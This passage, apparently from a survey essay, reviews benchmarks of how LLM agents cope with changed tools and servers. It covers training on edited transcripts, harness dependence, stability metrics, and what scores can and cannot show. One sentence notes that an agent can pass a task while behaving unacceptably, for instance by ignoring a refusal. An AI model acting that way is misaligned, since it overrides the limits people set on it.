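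Hui and colleagues trained a small model, STT-Agent-4B, on tasks like those in *STT-Arena*. They took 2,212 transcripts, reordered, deleted or rewrote tool calls to remove wasteful or mistaken steps, trained the model on the edited transcripts, and then let it practise on further tasks with rewards. The abstract claims that the model outperforms frontier models on the benchmark, but in the paper's own results it scored 27.17%, behind Claude Opus 4.6 at 35.39% and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 32.16%. The introduction makes the more modest claim that it matches GLM-5.1. Its score is still strong for a model with four billion parameters, since the larger Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B scored only 12.48%.

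The benchmark and the training tasks come from the same pipeline, and Hui and colleagues chose which mistakes to remove after studying how models failed on *STT-Arena*. The gain may therefore partly reflect familiarity with how the test was built. The model's lead on the impossible tasks, which all require the same response, also suggests this.

Training can also make a skill depend on the harness. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained models on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores such as putting a plate on the coffee table. The simplest harness gave a one-line description of each tool. The richest gave fuller descriptions, a list of the tools the agent could use at each step, and a reminder of what it was carrying. After training, they merged the 13 tools into five. For instance, `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` became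 `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`. The new instructions described the new format.

Agents trained in the bare harness did about as well on the original tools as agents trained in a richer one, but their success dropped drastically when the tools were merged. Adding the richer harness only after training worked less well than training with it. Two agents with nearly the same clean score can therefore differ greatly after a change because of how they were trained. However, the richer harness relies on the simulator to calculate which tools are valid at each step, and few real services could supply such a list.

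### Which claims a score can support

Scores directly support claims about the conditions that produced them, for example, that Grok-4.20 without reasoning failed most of its runs on the altered Endless Terminals tasks. They also support comparisons under the same conditions, for example, that GPT-OSS-120B lost more points than Kimi-2.6 on those tasks.

Even a comparison depends on what the score rewards. Liu and colleagues combine performance and stability in one figure. For each task, they take the average score $\mu$ over the three versions of the servers, subtract the standard deviation $\sigma$, and then average over all tasks $\mathcal{U}$:

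$$\text{ECS} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|}\sum_{u \in \mathcal{U}} (\mu_u - \sigma_u)$$

Gemma-4-31B gets 4.45 on this measure and GPT-5.1 gets 4.32, although GPT-5.1 had the higher average score with all three versions. Gemma scores higher here because its results varied less. Any variation lowers a model's score, even an improvement from one version to the next. It is therefore fair to conclude that Gemma is more stable here, but not that it is the better choice after an update.

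A low score is only a lower limit on how well a model can adapt, because the model may do better with a different prompt or harness. ToolMaze's general warning and Ye's "adaptive" instruction each helped some models adapt. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, giving GPT-5.4 a memory module raised its score on the most heavily modified servers from 6.24 to 6.71. The published comparison covers only those servers, so the memory may have helped GPT-5.4 generally rather than with the changes.

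A high score also can't establish that an agent is safe to deploy. An agent that passes all of 300 independent runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 1%, since the upper end of the 95% interval after $n$ runs without a failure is about $3/n$. That bound applies only to changes like those in the test. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their own benchmark doesn't cover several changes at once, very long tasks or open-ended use. An agent can also succeed while behaving unacceptably along the way, for instance by ignoring a refusal.

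### From a benchmark to everyday work

To estimate how much changes will cost an agent in real use, one also has to know how often they happen. If $q_k$ is the share of tasks that meet a change of kind $k$, and $\Delta_k$ is the adaptation gap for that kind, the overall loss is

$$L = \sum_k q_k\,\Delta_k$$

assuming that each task meets at most one change and that the gaps carry over to real work. Singh and colleagues' average gap of 30.7 points would cost an agent 0.3 points if one task in a hundred met such a change, and 6.1 points if one in five did. The benchmark can't supply these frequencies, because its designers chose the changes to cover a range of difficulty.

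The mix matters as well. In ToolMaze, with the standard instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 28.0 points after a temporary error and 71.2 after a temporary wrong answer. If 5% of its real tasks met an error and 1% met a wrong answer (invented figures), the loss would be

$$0.05 \times 28.0 + 0.01 \times 71.2 \approx 2.1 \text{ points}$$

A third of that comes from the much rarer wrong answers. A benchmark with the same number of each weights the two gaps equally, which would give about 3.0 points.

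Liu and colleagues collected release histories that offer some early evidence of how often each kind of change happens in real use. In published code, the most common updates were rewritten tool descriptions and new tools, while developers of remotely hosted servers more often adjusted parameters. Failures that return an error are also common, since rejected requests and internal server errors accounted for most of the decline in working servers. Many of those servers are probably small projects, so an agent that uses a bank's or an airline's systems may encounter far fewer broken tools.

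Simulated updates may also be less varied than real ones. Liu and colleagues used two code models to measure how similar updates are. Their simulated updates resembled real ones (0.52 and 0.53, where 1 means identical) slightly more than consecutive real updates resembled each other (0.46 and 0.45). They take this as evidence that the simulation imitates developers well. It could equally mean that the simulation produces typical updates and leaves out the odd ones, which are most likely to surprise an agent. A company could avoid the problem by replaying updates from its own tools' histories and keeping the notes the agent had saved before each update.
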